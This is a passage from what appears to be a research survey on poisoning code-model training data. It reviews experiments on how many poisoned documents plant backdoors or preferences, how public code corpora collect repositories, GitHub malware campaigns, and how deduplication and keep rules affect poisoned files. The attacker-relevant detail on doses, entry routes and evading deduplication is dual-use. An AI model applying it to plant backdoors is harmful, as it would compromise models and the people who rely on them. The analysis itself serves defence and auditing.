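Hu and colleagues also trained models on far fewer poisoned documents, but ran each combination only once. In the table, the corpus grows with the model, and both percentages are for the finished agent.

| Trigger | Model size | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Poison rate | Pass@32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.6B | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
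| Rare | 0.6B | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| Rare | 0.6B | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Rare | 1.7B | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| Rare | 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| Rare | 4B | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| Rare | 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Rare | 4B | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
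| Ordinary | 0.6B | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | 0.6B | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | 1.7B | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | 1.7B | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | 4B | 100 billion | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

The agent never issued the command in the five runs with 250 poisoned documents. The most striking positive result was a 1.4% success rate in the largest model with 2,500 documents. That means at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 14 of the 1,000 test prompts, or roughly 22 successes in 32,000 attempts. Clean models had none, so the backdoor was probably present. But twenty times as much poison produced successes on only 8 prompts, so these runs can't show how the success rate changes with dose when doses are low.

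These results also don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% and the 4-billion-parameter model only 0.8%. The smaller model's higher poison rate could explain the gap, but chance differences between runs seem at least as likely an explanation, because the same model averaged only 4.0% in the main experiment, with ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the poison rate.

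The biggest gap concerns the most successful attack, the ordinary-string trigger in the largest model. Hu and colleagues found that 250 documents had no effect and that about 500,000 made the attack succeed on 92.7% of prompts. They tested no number in between, so the number needed could be anywhere in that 2,000-fold range.

Hu and colleagues' 250 documents are also not directly comparable to Souly and colleagues' 250. The rates in Hu and colleagues' study imply that each document averaged about 200 tokens, an eighth of the length of Souly and colleagues'. Hu and colleagues' 250 documents therefore held only about 50,000 tokens, less than a third of what Souly and colleagues' 100 documents held, and those 100 failed to produce even gibberish. Hu and colleagues' 2,500-document runs, with about 500,000 tokens, are a closer match to Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. It is still unknown whether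 the number of documents or the amount of poisoned text matters more. The difference has practical importance for source code, where files range from a few lines to thousands.

### A planted preference that fades

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied poison without a trigger. They tried to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text at 40 tokens per parameter. The poison was short texts in the style of online comments, making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of tokens. The researchers tested how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

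Before post-training, a 0.1% poisoning rate raised that share by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. At 0.001%, the increase grew with the model, from 3.0 points at 65 million parameters to 11.2 points at 1.3 billion. The larger models also trained on larger corpora, where the same rate means more poisoned data, so this trend doesn't by itself show that larger models are easier to sway.

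Comparing models by the amount of poison removes most of the difference. At 0.01%, the smallest model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference moved by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the model with 709 million parameters trained on about 284,000, and its preference moved by 11.1 points. With roughly ten times as much poison, again at rates a factor of ten apart, the two models moved by 18.6 and 17.6 points. Graf and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test this, but their data fit a near-constant amount of poison quite well, even though the attack had to compete with clean text about two well-known companies.

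Each experiment, however, drew its poison from only 40 short texts, so the higher doses must have repeated them many thousands of times. An attacker whose files are deduplicated couldn't rely on such repetition. The test questions also resembled the poison in style.

Fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples removed most of the preference, and removed more of it in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, about 40%. The model with 1.3 billion parameters kept 2.6 of 19.0, about 14%, and the one with 709 million kept 0.9 of 20.7, about 4%. When the researchers removed the question-and-answer labels from the poison to make it look more natural, the model with 1.3 billion parameters kept none of the preference after fine-tuning.

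### How the results fit together

Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived post-training better in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found that preferences survived less well in larger models. A plausible explanation is that clean examples almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them may do little to remove the response. A preference without a trigger shows up in ordinary answers, which chat training changes directly. Neither team tested this explanation.

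Some planted preferences last through post-training, as Zhang and colleagues found. Their models had trained on 100 million poisoned tokens, about twice as many as Graf and colleagues' largest model did at the same poisoning rate. The two teams also used different examples for post-training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, vulnerability clearly increased with model size for only one attack, which made a model repeat its private instructions.

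The disagreement over 250 documents is smaller than it seems. Souly and colleagues showed that the number needed for one simple backdoor stayed about the same as the corpus grew, but other behaviours may need a different number. Their backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which requires no precise output, and they tested for it straight after pretraining. To issue the attacker's command, an agent has to reproduce an exact address in the middle of an unrelated task, after a long course of clean training. A harder behaviour like this could need 5,000 or 50,000 documents, and that number could also stay about the same as the corpus grows. Hu and colleagues' single runs are too few to show whether it does.

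This means that poisoning a model through public code is easier than the old percentages implied, but harder than the figure of 250 suggests. If the threshold is a count, a larger training corpus gives an attacker more places to plant files without raising the number required, so defenders can't rely on dilution. They also can't work out how many files would be dangerous without first specifying what those files are meant to teach the model.

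### Clean examples that help, and better-chosen poison

Extra clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. These examples had no effect on their own. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the name, the model answered in German in 72% of cases where the name appeared and in none where it didn't.

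The likely reason is that clean examples of the same task let the model learn that the planted behaviour goes with the name. If every example contains both the task and the name, the model can't learn which of them matters. In the simple regression model that Clarke and colleagues propose, the effect with unlimited clean data approaches 1/(1 + c/p), where p is the number of poisoned examples and c is a constant. This limit depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, which is one theoretical reason for Souly and colleagues' finding.

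The effect has limits that matter for pretraining. Unrelated clean data didn't produce it in the German experiment, and even with 100,000 suitable clean examples the model needed about 500 poisoned ones. When the average batch held less than one poisoned example, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again, and planted files in a large code corpus would be far sparser than that. Clarke and colleagues didn't test pretraining, so their result is more useful to auditors, because a suspicious set of files that has no effect when tested alone may still plant a backdoor in a larger corpus.

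The choice of poisoned examples matters too. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with three different backdoors, keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed and changing only which examples were poisoned. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. In their test closest to programming, a 4-billion-parameter model translated requests into shell commands. When they added twelve selected poisoned examples to 200 clean ones, the model inserted a malicious command 67% of the time, compared with 47% for the best of the random sets they tried.

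Sets of poisoned examples were effective partly because the examples varied. In one test, four well-chosen examples succeeded 76% of the time, while four copies of the best single example never succeeded. Counting poisoned files can therefore overstate the threat if the files are nearly identical and understate it if the attacker has chosen them carefully.

Careful selection takes a lot of compute, however. Muhamed and colleagues used 200 to 3,000 fine-tuning runs to find their best sets, and nobody could do that many full pretraining runs. An attacker might instead search on a small model and hope that the chosen set also works on the larger one. Sets chosen for Llama beat random ones on six of nine other models for two of the backdoors, and on four of nine for the third.

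The same study suggests that the number of poisoned examples isn't the only thing that matters. Doubling the clean data while keeping the selected poison fixed cut the attack's success to 0% under a training method that processes all the data at once. With ordinary small batches, success still reached 71% in some runs. The poison sets held only a few examples each, so they may have been close to the minimum, where even modest dilution can make the attack fail.

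### The lowest doses that worked

The next table gives, for each aim, the smallest dose that had a measured effect in the pretraining experiments. Some of those effects are tiny. Most studies tried only a few doses, so the true minimum may be lower. Where a study reported only a rate, the dose is given in tokens.

| Aim | Study | Model size | Lowest effective count | Poison rate | Effect | Nearest lower dose tried |
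|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Souly and colleagues | 600M to 13B | 250 documents (420,000 tokens) | 0.0035% to 0.00016% | Perplexity up by more than 200, before post-training | 100 documents: failed |
| Gibberish after a trigger | Zhang and colleagues | 604M to 7B | 1 million tokens | 0.001% | Frequent gibberish after post-training | 100,000 tokens: no clear effect |
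| Planted command, rare trigger | Hu and colleagues | 0.6B | 2,500 documents | 0.003% | 0.1% Pass@32 | 250 documents: none |
| Planted command, rare trigger | Hu and colleagues | 1.7B | 50,000 documents | 0.025% | 20.8% Pass@32 | 250 documents: none |
| Planted command, rare trigger | Hu and colleagues | 4B | 2,500 documents | 0.0005% | 1.4% Pass@32 | Not tested |
| Planted command, ordinary trigger | Hu and colleagues | 0.6B | about 500,000 documents | 0.1% | 13.1% Pass@32 | 2,500 documents: none |
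| Planted command, ordinary trigger | Hu and colleagues | 1.7B | about 500,000 documents | 0.1% | 51.9% Pass@32 | 2,500 documents: none |
| Planted command, ordinary trigger | Hu and colleagues | 4B | about 500,000 documents | 0.1% | 92.7% Pass@32 | 250 documents: none |
| Preference for a company, no trigger | Graf and colleagues | 65M | about 26,000 tokens | 0.001% | 3.0 points before post-training, 1.8 after | Not tested |
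| Preference for a company, no trigger | Graf and colleagues | 1.3B | about 520,000 tokens | 0.001% | 11.2 points before post-training, 2.3 after | Not tested |
| Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger | Zhang and colleagues | 604M to 7B | None found | 0.1% was the only rate tested | No measurable effect after post-training | Not tested |

### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments tried to make a model write insecure code, and none pretrained a model mainly on code. Hu and colleagues used web text, as did Graf and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues used a sample of Dolma, which is mostly ordinary text. The studies that targeted insecure code used far smaller training sets. Applying the 250-document result to a planted repository therefore assumes that it holds for a different kind of data and a different behaviour.

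It may not carry over neatly. Clean text rarely or never contains the triggers of the gibberish and command backdoors, so those attacks didn't have to compete with clean examples of the trigger, as an attack on a popular library would. A useful vulnerability also has to fit the program around it. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command and say it remains open whether an attacker could plant vulnerabilities tailored to each codebase as durably. But an insecure default, such as a switched-off security check, can also be a short fixed string, so it may be closer to their command than to a tailored vulnerability.

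Souly and colleagues didn't put the models they backdoored to output gibberish through realistic post-training, so nobody knows whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive it in a model with 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues had no midtraining stage. If developers selected a planted file for that stage, its effective dose would rise, and if they didn't, the additional clean training could weaken the backdoor.

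Finally, the experiments used models much smaller than the largest ones. The largest corpus used to test a constant number of poisoned documents held 260 billion tokens, about a nineteenth of the code in The Stack v3 alone. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would make up less than 0.00001% of the tokens in The Stack v3's code. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their own because attack success rose with every increase in model size, but that trend covers only three sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters.

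## Which repositories are collected, and how many an attacker would need

An attacker who publishes files on GitHub first needs a model developer to copy them into a training set. An unknown repository with no stars would be eligible for most of the largest public code corpora, although some require a particular kind of licence.

### What the large corpora copy

For the first version of The Stack, Kocetkov and colleagues took repository names from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity. The log includes pushes of new commits, so a new repository can appear in it even if nobody else has noticed the project. It yielded 220.92 million names from January 2015 to March 2022. The team managed to download 137.36 million of these repositories. Some of the others no longer existed or had become private.

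The team ignored popularity, but it kept a file only if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence, which lets other people reuse code with few conditions. The team could not detect a licence in about 82% of the repositories. The licence rule left 317 million of the 1.63 billion files in 30 popular programming languages.

Keeping only permissively licensed files wouldn't stop an attacker, who can choose the licence for any repository they publish. It could even help them, because if every poisoned file has a permissive licence, the rule removes four-fifths of all files but none of the poisoned ones, which raises their share about fivefold. Their number stays the same, so this matters less if an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned files rather than a fixed share.

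*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a different source, Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public code. In February 2023 the archive held more than 12 billion distinct files from over 180 million projects, according to *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023). The Stack v2 started from the latest archived version of every GitHub repository's main branch as of September 2023, and it accepted files without a licence. A little-known repository was therefore eligible once the archive's crawler had visited it. The Stack v3, which Hugging Face crawled directly from GitHub, is about as open to such repositories.

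Lists of popular repositories are far shorter. *Code2LoRA* (2026) used 512 Python repositories, all with at least 300 stars, an MIT licence and recent activity. A new repository couldn't get onto such a list unless people starred it or its owner obtained fake stars.

However, a star threshold protects only the source it applies to. The daVinci-LLM team required at least ten stars in its own crawl but also used Nvidia's Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v1 corpus. *daVinci-LLM* describes that corpus as filtered by licence and deduplicated, and mentions no star requirement for it. A repository with fewer than ten stars could therefore have come in with Nvidia's data.

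Rare programming languages are a special case because so little code is available. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a search for every MIT-licensed GitHub repository with the topic tag "Pharo", the name of the language. The search found 748 repositories, and filtering reduced them to 415. Owners choose their own tags, so an attacker could have tagged planted repositories to match the search. Ten that passed the filters would have made up over 2% of the collection.

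Some corpora include commits as well as finished files. One is StarCoderData, a cleaned subset of The Stack, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). A malicious change that the owner reverses disappears from the latest version of the repository but may remain in the commits.

Training code also comes from general web crawls. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set that combines permissively licensed repositories with code-containing web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. An attacker targeting that part of the data needs only a web page, not a repository.

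| Corpus | What the developers copied | Size | Would an unknown new repository be eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | Repositories named in GH Archive | 137 million repositories | Yes, with a permissive licence |
| The Stack v2 | GitHub repositories in Software Heritage | Over 3 billion files | Yes, with a permissive licence or none, once archived |
| The Stack v3 | Direct crawl of GitHub | 224 million repositories | Yes, with a permissive licence or none |
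| StarCoderData | Part of The Stack, plus issues and commits | 783 GB | Yes, if The Stack included it |
| *Code2LoRA* | Python repositories with at least 300 stars | 512 repositories | No |
| Pharo collection | Repositories with a topic tag and an MIT licence | 415 repositories | Possibly |
| Mellum2 | Licensed repositories, web pages and other text | 10.6 trillion tokens, including ordinary text | Probably, and a web page could be enough |

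Developers also differ in how often they train on the files they collect. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes three passes over Nvidia's repository code in the first phase of training and another in the last. The model would therefore train on a planted file in that code four times, though Aghakhani and colleagues' ten-pass experiment suggests that repetition may add little. The model also trained on machine-written reviews, rewrites and translations of the code.

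### How malicious code gets into public repositories

An attacker's simplest route is to create a new repository. Kaspersky's *Malicious code on GitHub* advises developers to check the account's age, the project's date and its number of stars. A corpus builder can check these automatically, but they are weak evidence of malice. The student's tide program would look just as suspicious, and excluding every new or unstarred project would remove a lot of legitimate code.

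Attackers can make a new repository look more established by copying a real project. *I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub* describes how a developer found about 10,000 such copies. Each included the original commits and contributors, plus a link to a zip file containing malware. GitHub didn't list the copies as forks, so The Stack v3's rule against forks with few stars wouldn't exclude them.

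The copying also leaves evidence, because the same commits appear in an older repository under another owner. The developer used the public activity log to narrow millions of pushes to about 40,000 candidates, then checked their latest commits. A corpus builder could run a similar comparison. Most of these copies would add little to a training set, because their source code duplicates the original and the malware is in an archive that a code crawler wouldn't normally unpack.

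Other copies have malicious lines in the code itself. Sophos' *GitHub blighted by researcher who created thousands of malicious projects* describes thousands of cloned projects that appeared within about three weeks and were identical to the originals except for a few added lines. A corpus builder who knows which project is the original could find the added lines by comparing the two.

A third route is to get a change accepted by a real project. Outsiders usually propose changes through a pull request, which maintainers can inspect before merging. Once merged, the code benefits from the project's age, stars and reputation. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since March* (2026) reports malicious pull requests aimed at projects including Microsoft's VS Code editor and the web framework Rails, though being targeted doesn't mean a project accepted the code. A corpus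 builder can't review every past contribution, but can look for changes that maintainers later reversed as malicious.

Hijacked accounts are the hardest to recognise from a project's profile. The attacker uses a real developer's credentials to alter a repository that may be years old, so checks on age and popularity don't help. According to ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026), malware on developers' computers rewrote existing commits in the PolinRider campaign but kept their authors, messages and dates, so the list of commits would look normal.

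Overwriting a branch can give the attacker away. Developers of Plone, a system for managing websites, reported finding malicious-looking code pushed from a former contributor's account (Openwall, 2026). They noticed it because some pull requests had an automatic GitHub note that someone had overwritten a branch.

Corpus builders can look for the same sign by comparing a repository with an older archived copy. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* reports rewritten histories in 1.22 million of 111 million archived repositories, or about 1.1%. Developers often have legitimate reasons to rewrite history, so a mismatch doesn't prove an attack, but it does narrow down which repositories to inspect.

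### How large the malware campaigns have become

PolinRider, a campaign that researchers link to North Korea, shows how many repositories one campaign can reach. OpenSourceMalware had confirmed 675 affected repositories by March 2026, 1,951 by April, and 4,367 across 2,152 owners by July. In November, the security firm Apiiro reported at least 7,609 across 2,330 accounts. ThreatRoundup takes those figures from The Hacker News' November 2026 report on the campaign.

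Two different organisations produced these counts, so they don't form a single growth curve. The November count has 74% more repositories than the July count but only 8% more accounts, which may partly reflect different methods. Apiiro also reported that attackers had altered 2,040 repositories between October 27 and November 6. A third firm, SafeDep, found the campaign's newest Python malware in 375 repositories belonging to 260 accounts.

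Other campaigns in 2026 were faster. In one, called Megalodon, an attacker used stolen credentials to push malicious commits to 5,561 repositories in about six hours on May 18, according to a SafeDep count reported by The Hacker News (2026).

A campaign in November began with 4,837 hijacked accounts. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports counts from two firms. Aikido counted 61,764 repositories where the attacker opened a pull request to test whether the account had access, and SafeDep counted 8,093 that received malicious commits in less than two days. SafeDep's figure is the relevant one for training data, but it still overstates the exposure because the attacker usually reversed the change within minutes. A crawler that copies only the latest version would have had to copy the repository before the reversal to collect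 the malicious code.

All these campaigns target people and their machines. PolinRider's operators steal passwords, developer credentials and cryptocurrency, and the November attacker wanted the credentials that projects use in automated builds. There is no evidence that the attackers intended the code for a training set.

The number of infected repositories is also a poor estimate of how many poisoned samples could reach a model's training data. In OpenSourceMalware's July search, 94% of the 2,417 newly found repositories had malware in a configuration file, and the code had two known variants, so deduplication might reduce thousands of such files to a handful. In another 142 repositories, the attackers had hidden the code in a font file, which code corpora normally exclude. The campaigns do show that attackers can alter thousands of public repositories, far more than some of the poisoning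 experiments would require.

### From files to repositories

By Kocetkov and colleagues' figures, the average repository has 377 files, or about 38 if each distinct file is counted only once across the whole collection. A few very large projects can raise such an average, but a repository with 250 files wouldn't stand out for its size alone. In principle, then, one repository could supply the 250 documents that produced Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

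An attacker who relies on one repository risks losing all the poisoned code in a single takedown. Limits on repository size can also force the attacker to use more than one. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* describes a filter that drops any repository that exceeds 2 million tokens or loses most of its files in deduplication.

Deduplication limits what extra copies of a repository can add. If developers deduplicate individual files, ten copies of one planted repository supply only one set of files. The Stack v2 compared whole repositories in an early step, where changing one file is enough to make two copies count as different. It compared individual files later, so the unchanged files would still count as duplicates.

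Leaving aside losses to deduplication and quality filters, a rough estimate of the number of repositories needed is:

repositories = N / (k × s)

Here N is the number of poisoned files the attacker wants in the corpus, k is the number each repository can contribute, and s is the share of repositories still available when the crawler arrives.

Suppose an attacker needs N = 250 files to be collected, a corpus builder accepts at most 50 files from any repository, and half of the planted repositories disappear before the crawl. The 50-file limit and the 50% loss are assumptions chosen for illustration. The attacker would need 250 / (50 × 0.5) = 10 repositories to have 250 files collected on average. But if each repository independently had a 50% chance of remaining, fewer than five would be left about 38% of the time, and the attacker would fall short. With 14 repositories, the chance of falling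 short would be about 9%.

Takedowns are rarely independent. If all the repositories belong to one account, suspending it removes them all. Spreading files across accounts has a similar weakness. Once someone had recognised the pattern shared by the 10,000 altered copies, GitHub began deleting the listed repositories. According to the developer, however, GitHub left up similar repositories that were not on the original list.

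Under the same assumptions, an attacker would need 100 repositories for N = 2,500. Without the 50-file cap, one repository could hold all 2,500 files, but if they averaged 1,680 tokens each, as Souly and colleagues' documents did, they would total 4.2 million tokens. Under the 2-million-token limit, the attacker would need at least three repositories even if none disappeared.

| Assumption | Repositories for 250 files | Repositories for 2,500 files |
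|---|---|---|
| No limit and no takedowns | 1 | 1 |
| Limit of 2 million tokens, no takedowns | 1 | 3 |
| At most 50 files each, no takedowns | 5 | 50 |
| At most 50 files each, half removed | 10 | 100 |
| One file each, no takedowns | 250 | 2,500 |
| One file each, half removed | 500 | 5,000 |

Even the largest number in the table is below Apiiro's count for PolinRider. An attacker with that many hijacked repositories could put one file in each, so a cap per repository would not help. The cap is more useful against someone who controls only a few accounts.

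The estimate also assumes that the model trains on each file as a separate document. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* describes how some developers join a repository's files into one long sequence so that the model can learn how they relate. 250 planted files from one repository could then become a single document, or a few long pieces processed close together. Souly and colleagues' attack was less efficient when poisoned examples shared a batch, but they didn't test joined files. Planting 250 files in one repository may therefore not have the same effect as spreading them across a corpus.

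## What deduplication removes from a set of poisoned files

Programmers copy so much code on GitHub that builders of large corpora discard most of the copies before training. Several poisoning experiments used sets of near-identical files. The 160 poisoned files in Aghakhani and colleagues' study were variations on ten files, so a corpus builder who keeps one file from each group of near-copies would keep at most ten of them. Deduplication removes almost no poisoned files that differ from each other and from everything else in the corpus.

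### Exact copies

Exact deduplication computes a hash, a short code, from each file's contents and keeps one file per hash. Identical files have identical hashes, and in practice different files have different ones, so there is no need to compare the text itself. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes a code model released with its training data, reports that nearly 75% of the files collected were exact copies of others.

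However, changing a single character gives a file a new hash, so this step alone misses any edited copy. Some builders tidy the code first. *Code2Doc* (2025), for example, describes removing comments and collapsing whitespace before comparing functions, which catches copies that differ only in comments or whitespace.

### How software recognises near-copies

Near-deduplication starts by splitting each file into tokens and listing every run of consecutive tokens of a fixed length, often five. Programmers call these runs shingles. Two files are similar if they have many shingles in common, and the usual measure is the Jaccard similarity. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) defines it as the size of the two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union:

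J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result is 1 if the files have exactly the same shingles and 0 if they have none in common.

A corpus of 7 billion files has about 25 billion billion pairs, far too many to compare this way. A method called MinHash replaces each file's shingles with a short signature. A hash function turns every shingle in a file into a number, and the software records only the smallest. It repeats this with a few hundred different hash functions, so the signature is a list of a few hundred numbers.

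The share of matching numbers in two files' signatures estimates the files' Jaccard similarity. Under any one function, each distinct shingle in the two files combined is equally likely to produce the smallest number. The signatures record the same number if that shingle is in both files, and different numbers otherwise. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity.

Even signatures take too long to compare pair by pair. The software cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and looks up which files agree on every number in a band. Two files with similarity s agree on a given band with probability s^r, and they fail to agree on all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability that the software notices the pair is:

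1 − (1 − s^r)^b

It then links the pairs into groups. If one file matches a second and the second matches a third, all three usually end up in the same group, even if the first and third are less alike.

### One pair that merges and one that doesn't

For UltraData-Code, Tu and colleagues used five-token shingles and 17 bands of 15 numbers. Suppose the student's tide program has 190 distinct shingles, and a classmate's lightly edited copy also has 190. If the two files share 180, they have 200 distinct shingles between them, and their similarity is 180/200, or 0.9. The chance that they match on all 15 numbers in a given band is 0.9^15, about 21%, and the chance that they match on at least one of the 17 bands is 98%.

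Another classmate wrote her own solution to the same exercise. Her program has 170 shingles, of which 120 also appear in the first student's. The two programs have 240 distinct shingles in total, so their similarity is 120/240, or 0.5. The chance that they agree on a given band is about 0.003%, and on at least one of the 17 about 0.05%, so both programs almost certainly stay in the corpus.

Chance plays a larger part between these cases. The software would detect 46% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and 8% of pairs with a similarity of 0.7, and the chance of detection is 50% at a similarity of about 0.81. Tu and colleagues also adjusted the rule by file type. One shared band is enough for a match between Go or Rust files, but Python files need three, which lowers the chance of detecting the edited tide program from 98% to 71%.

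Deduplication software catches large sets of near-identical files more easily than single pairs, because a file joins a group by matching any of its members. In a set of 16, if the software fails to match a file with the one most like it, it can still match that file with any of the other 14.

A file with a small malicious edit is also easy to match to the original. Replacing one ten-token line in a 1,000-token file changes only 14 of the 996 shingles, so the similarity to the original is still about 0.97. With the settings above, the two versions would almost certainly end up in the same group. Whether the altered version reaches the training set then depends on which file in the group the software keeps.

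### The settings in use

For the first version of The Stack, Kocetkov and colleagues compared single tokens and treated files as near-copies if their similarity was above 0.85. This removed 38.6% of the permissively licensed files left after exact deduplication, and 53.7% of their volume.

Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, checked those settings on 200,000 Python files. With single tokens, about 20% of the matches at 0.85 were false, probably because a set of single tokens ignores their order, so different programs with the same vocabulary can look alike. Moving to five-token shingles and a threshold of 0.7 removed a further 16% to 20% of files from data already deduplicated by the older process. *StarCoder* (2023) and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* report the same settings.

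The improved version still missed 24% of matches among files whose true similarity was above 0.85, down from 35%. Deduplication may therefore leave more than one file from a set of near-identical copies.

*Granite Code Models* (2024) describes a variant that uses the bands only to find candidate pairs, then checks each pair's actual similarity against a threshold of 0.7. The second step removes false matches but can't recover pairs that the bands missed.

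Huang and colleagues report 2,048 hash functions in 16 bands of 128. With those settings, the test would be very strict. Two files would have an even chance of matching only at a similarity of about 0.98, and the edited tide program would almost never match. If the two numbers are swapped, and the paper means 128 bands of 16, the even chance comes at about 0.72, close to what other teams use. An auditor would have to check the code to know which setting applies.

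### Single files or whole repositories

Most of these teams compare files, but Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder*, joined each repository's code into one long text and compared whole repositories. They did this to keep projects intact, since removing individual files can leave a program without parts it depends on.

Suppose somebody copies a project of 500 equally long files, poisons five of them and publishes the result. The copy as a whole is at least 98% similar to the original, so software that compares whole projects groups the two and keeps one. This removes all five poisoned files if the software keeps the original, however much each file has changed, but none of them if it keeps the copy.

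File-level deduplication compares each of the five poisoned files separately. The 495 unchanged files are exact copies, so they add nothing to the dataset. A poisoned file with a small edit is grouped with its original, and either version may be the one kept. A poisoned file that differs greatly from its original isn't grouped with it and stays in the dataset. Comparing whole repositories can therefore be the stronger defence when a few poisoned files sit inside a copy of a large project.

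The advantage reverses if the same poisoned file appears in 50 unrelated projects. Whole-repository comparison keeps all 50 copies because the projects differ, while comparison by file keeps only one. The PolinRider campaign looked more like this, because it put a few variants of the same malware into thousands of projects that had little else in common.

Huang and colleagues measured how much repetition rem"ained after file-level and repository-level deduplication of about 486 million Python files from 11 million repositories. File-level deduplication left 30.5 million files with 32.74 billion tokens. Repository-level deduplication left 7.5 million repositories with 99.47 billion tokens, about three times as many, and about 52 billion of those were in files identical to another file in the set. Running file-level deduplication on the repository-level result removed about 68% of its tokens.

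They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, and the model trained on the file-level version scored much higher on two standard programming tests. Builders therefore have a reason unrelated to security to prefer file-level comparison. They could also compare repositories first and then files, which would catch both the altered project and the repeated file.

### Which copy stays

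Once the software has grouped similar files, a keep rule determines which file in each group remains. The rule therefore determines whether a slightly altered file replaces its original or is removed, although such rules were not designed for security.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* describes preferring files from repositories with more stars and forks, and breaking ties by latest commit date. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, examined the program that did this and found that it ranks copies by licence before stars. Chopra also examined two widely used tools that don't rank copies. The deduplication script released by BigCode, the collaboration behind The Stack, keeps whichever copy came first in its input, and Hugging Face's data-processing library datatrove keeps an arbitrary one.

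A star-based rule keeps an original in a popular repository and removes an altered copy in an unknown one. It protects obscure code less, because if neither repository has stars or forks and the licences rank equally, the rule keeps the copy with the later date, which favours the altered one. Such ties could be common, since Ben Allal and colleagues found that more than 40% of the Python, Java and JavaScript files in their data came from repositories without a star. A rule that ranks by licence first could also keep an altered copy with a permissive licence over a popular original with none.

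A rule that keeps the copy from the repository with the most stars does harm when that repository is poisoned. If an attacker uses a hijacked account to alter a file in a well-known project, the rule keeps the altered version and removes the clean copies from other people's repositories as duplicates.

With a first-come rule, the outcome depends on the order of the input. If nine identical clean copies of a file and one altered copy are in random order, and near-deduplication handles all ten together, the altered copy has a one in ten chance of surviving. But most pipelines remove exact copies first, which reduces the nine clean files to one and raises the altered copy's chance to one in two. The original's popularity then has no effect unless the builder sorts the input by stars or some other sign of trust.

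Tu and colleagues rank the files in each group mainly by stars and keep about half of them. Deduplication still cut their data by roughly 40%, but a group of 16 near-identical poisoned files would leave about eight instead of one.

| Source and corpus | Unit compared | Settings | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocetkov and colleagues, The Stack | File | Single tokens, 0.85 | Enough files that every discarded one resembles a kept one |
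| Ben Allal and colleagues, SantaCoder | File | Five tokens, 0.7 | One per group |
| *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* | File | Five tokens, 0.7 | One per group, ranked by licence, stars, forks and date |
| *Granite Code Models* | File | 0.7, checked pair by pair | One per group |
| Huang and colleagues, OpenCoder | File | Five tokens, 2,048 hash functions | One per group, with the most stars and latest commit |
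| Tu and colleagues, UltraData-Code | File | Five tokens, 17 bands of 15 | About half of each group, ranked by stars first |
| Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder | Repository | Near-deduplication of joined files | Whole repositories |

### Corpora built from full histories

The keep rule matters even more when a corpus includes old versions of files. Chopra measured the histories of 306 randomly chosen public repositories. All had at least ten stars and 200 commits, so the sample covers active projects, not newly planted ones. A typical history held the equivalent of 19 copies of the project's current code. In a separate set of 25 mature projects, the figure was 89.

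Exact deduplication removes almost none of the saved copies, because each version differs from the last. BigCode's near-deduplication script, run across all versions at a threshold of 0.7, reduced the 19 copies to about two. Chopra knows of no published history corpus whose builders have near-deduplicated across versions. StarCoder's builders, for example, did not near-deduplicate their commit data.

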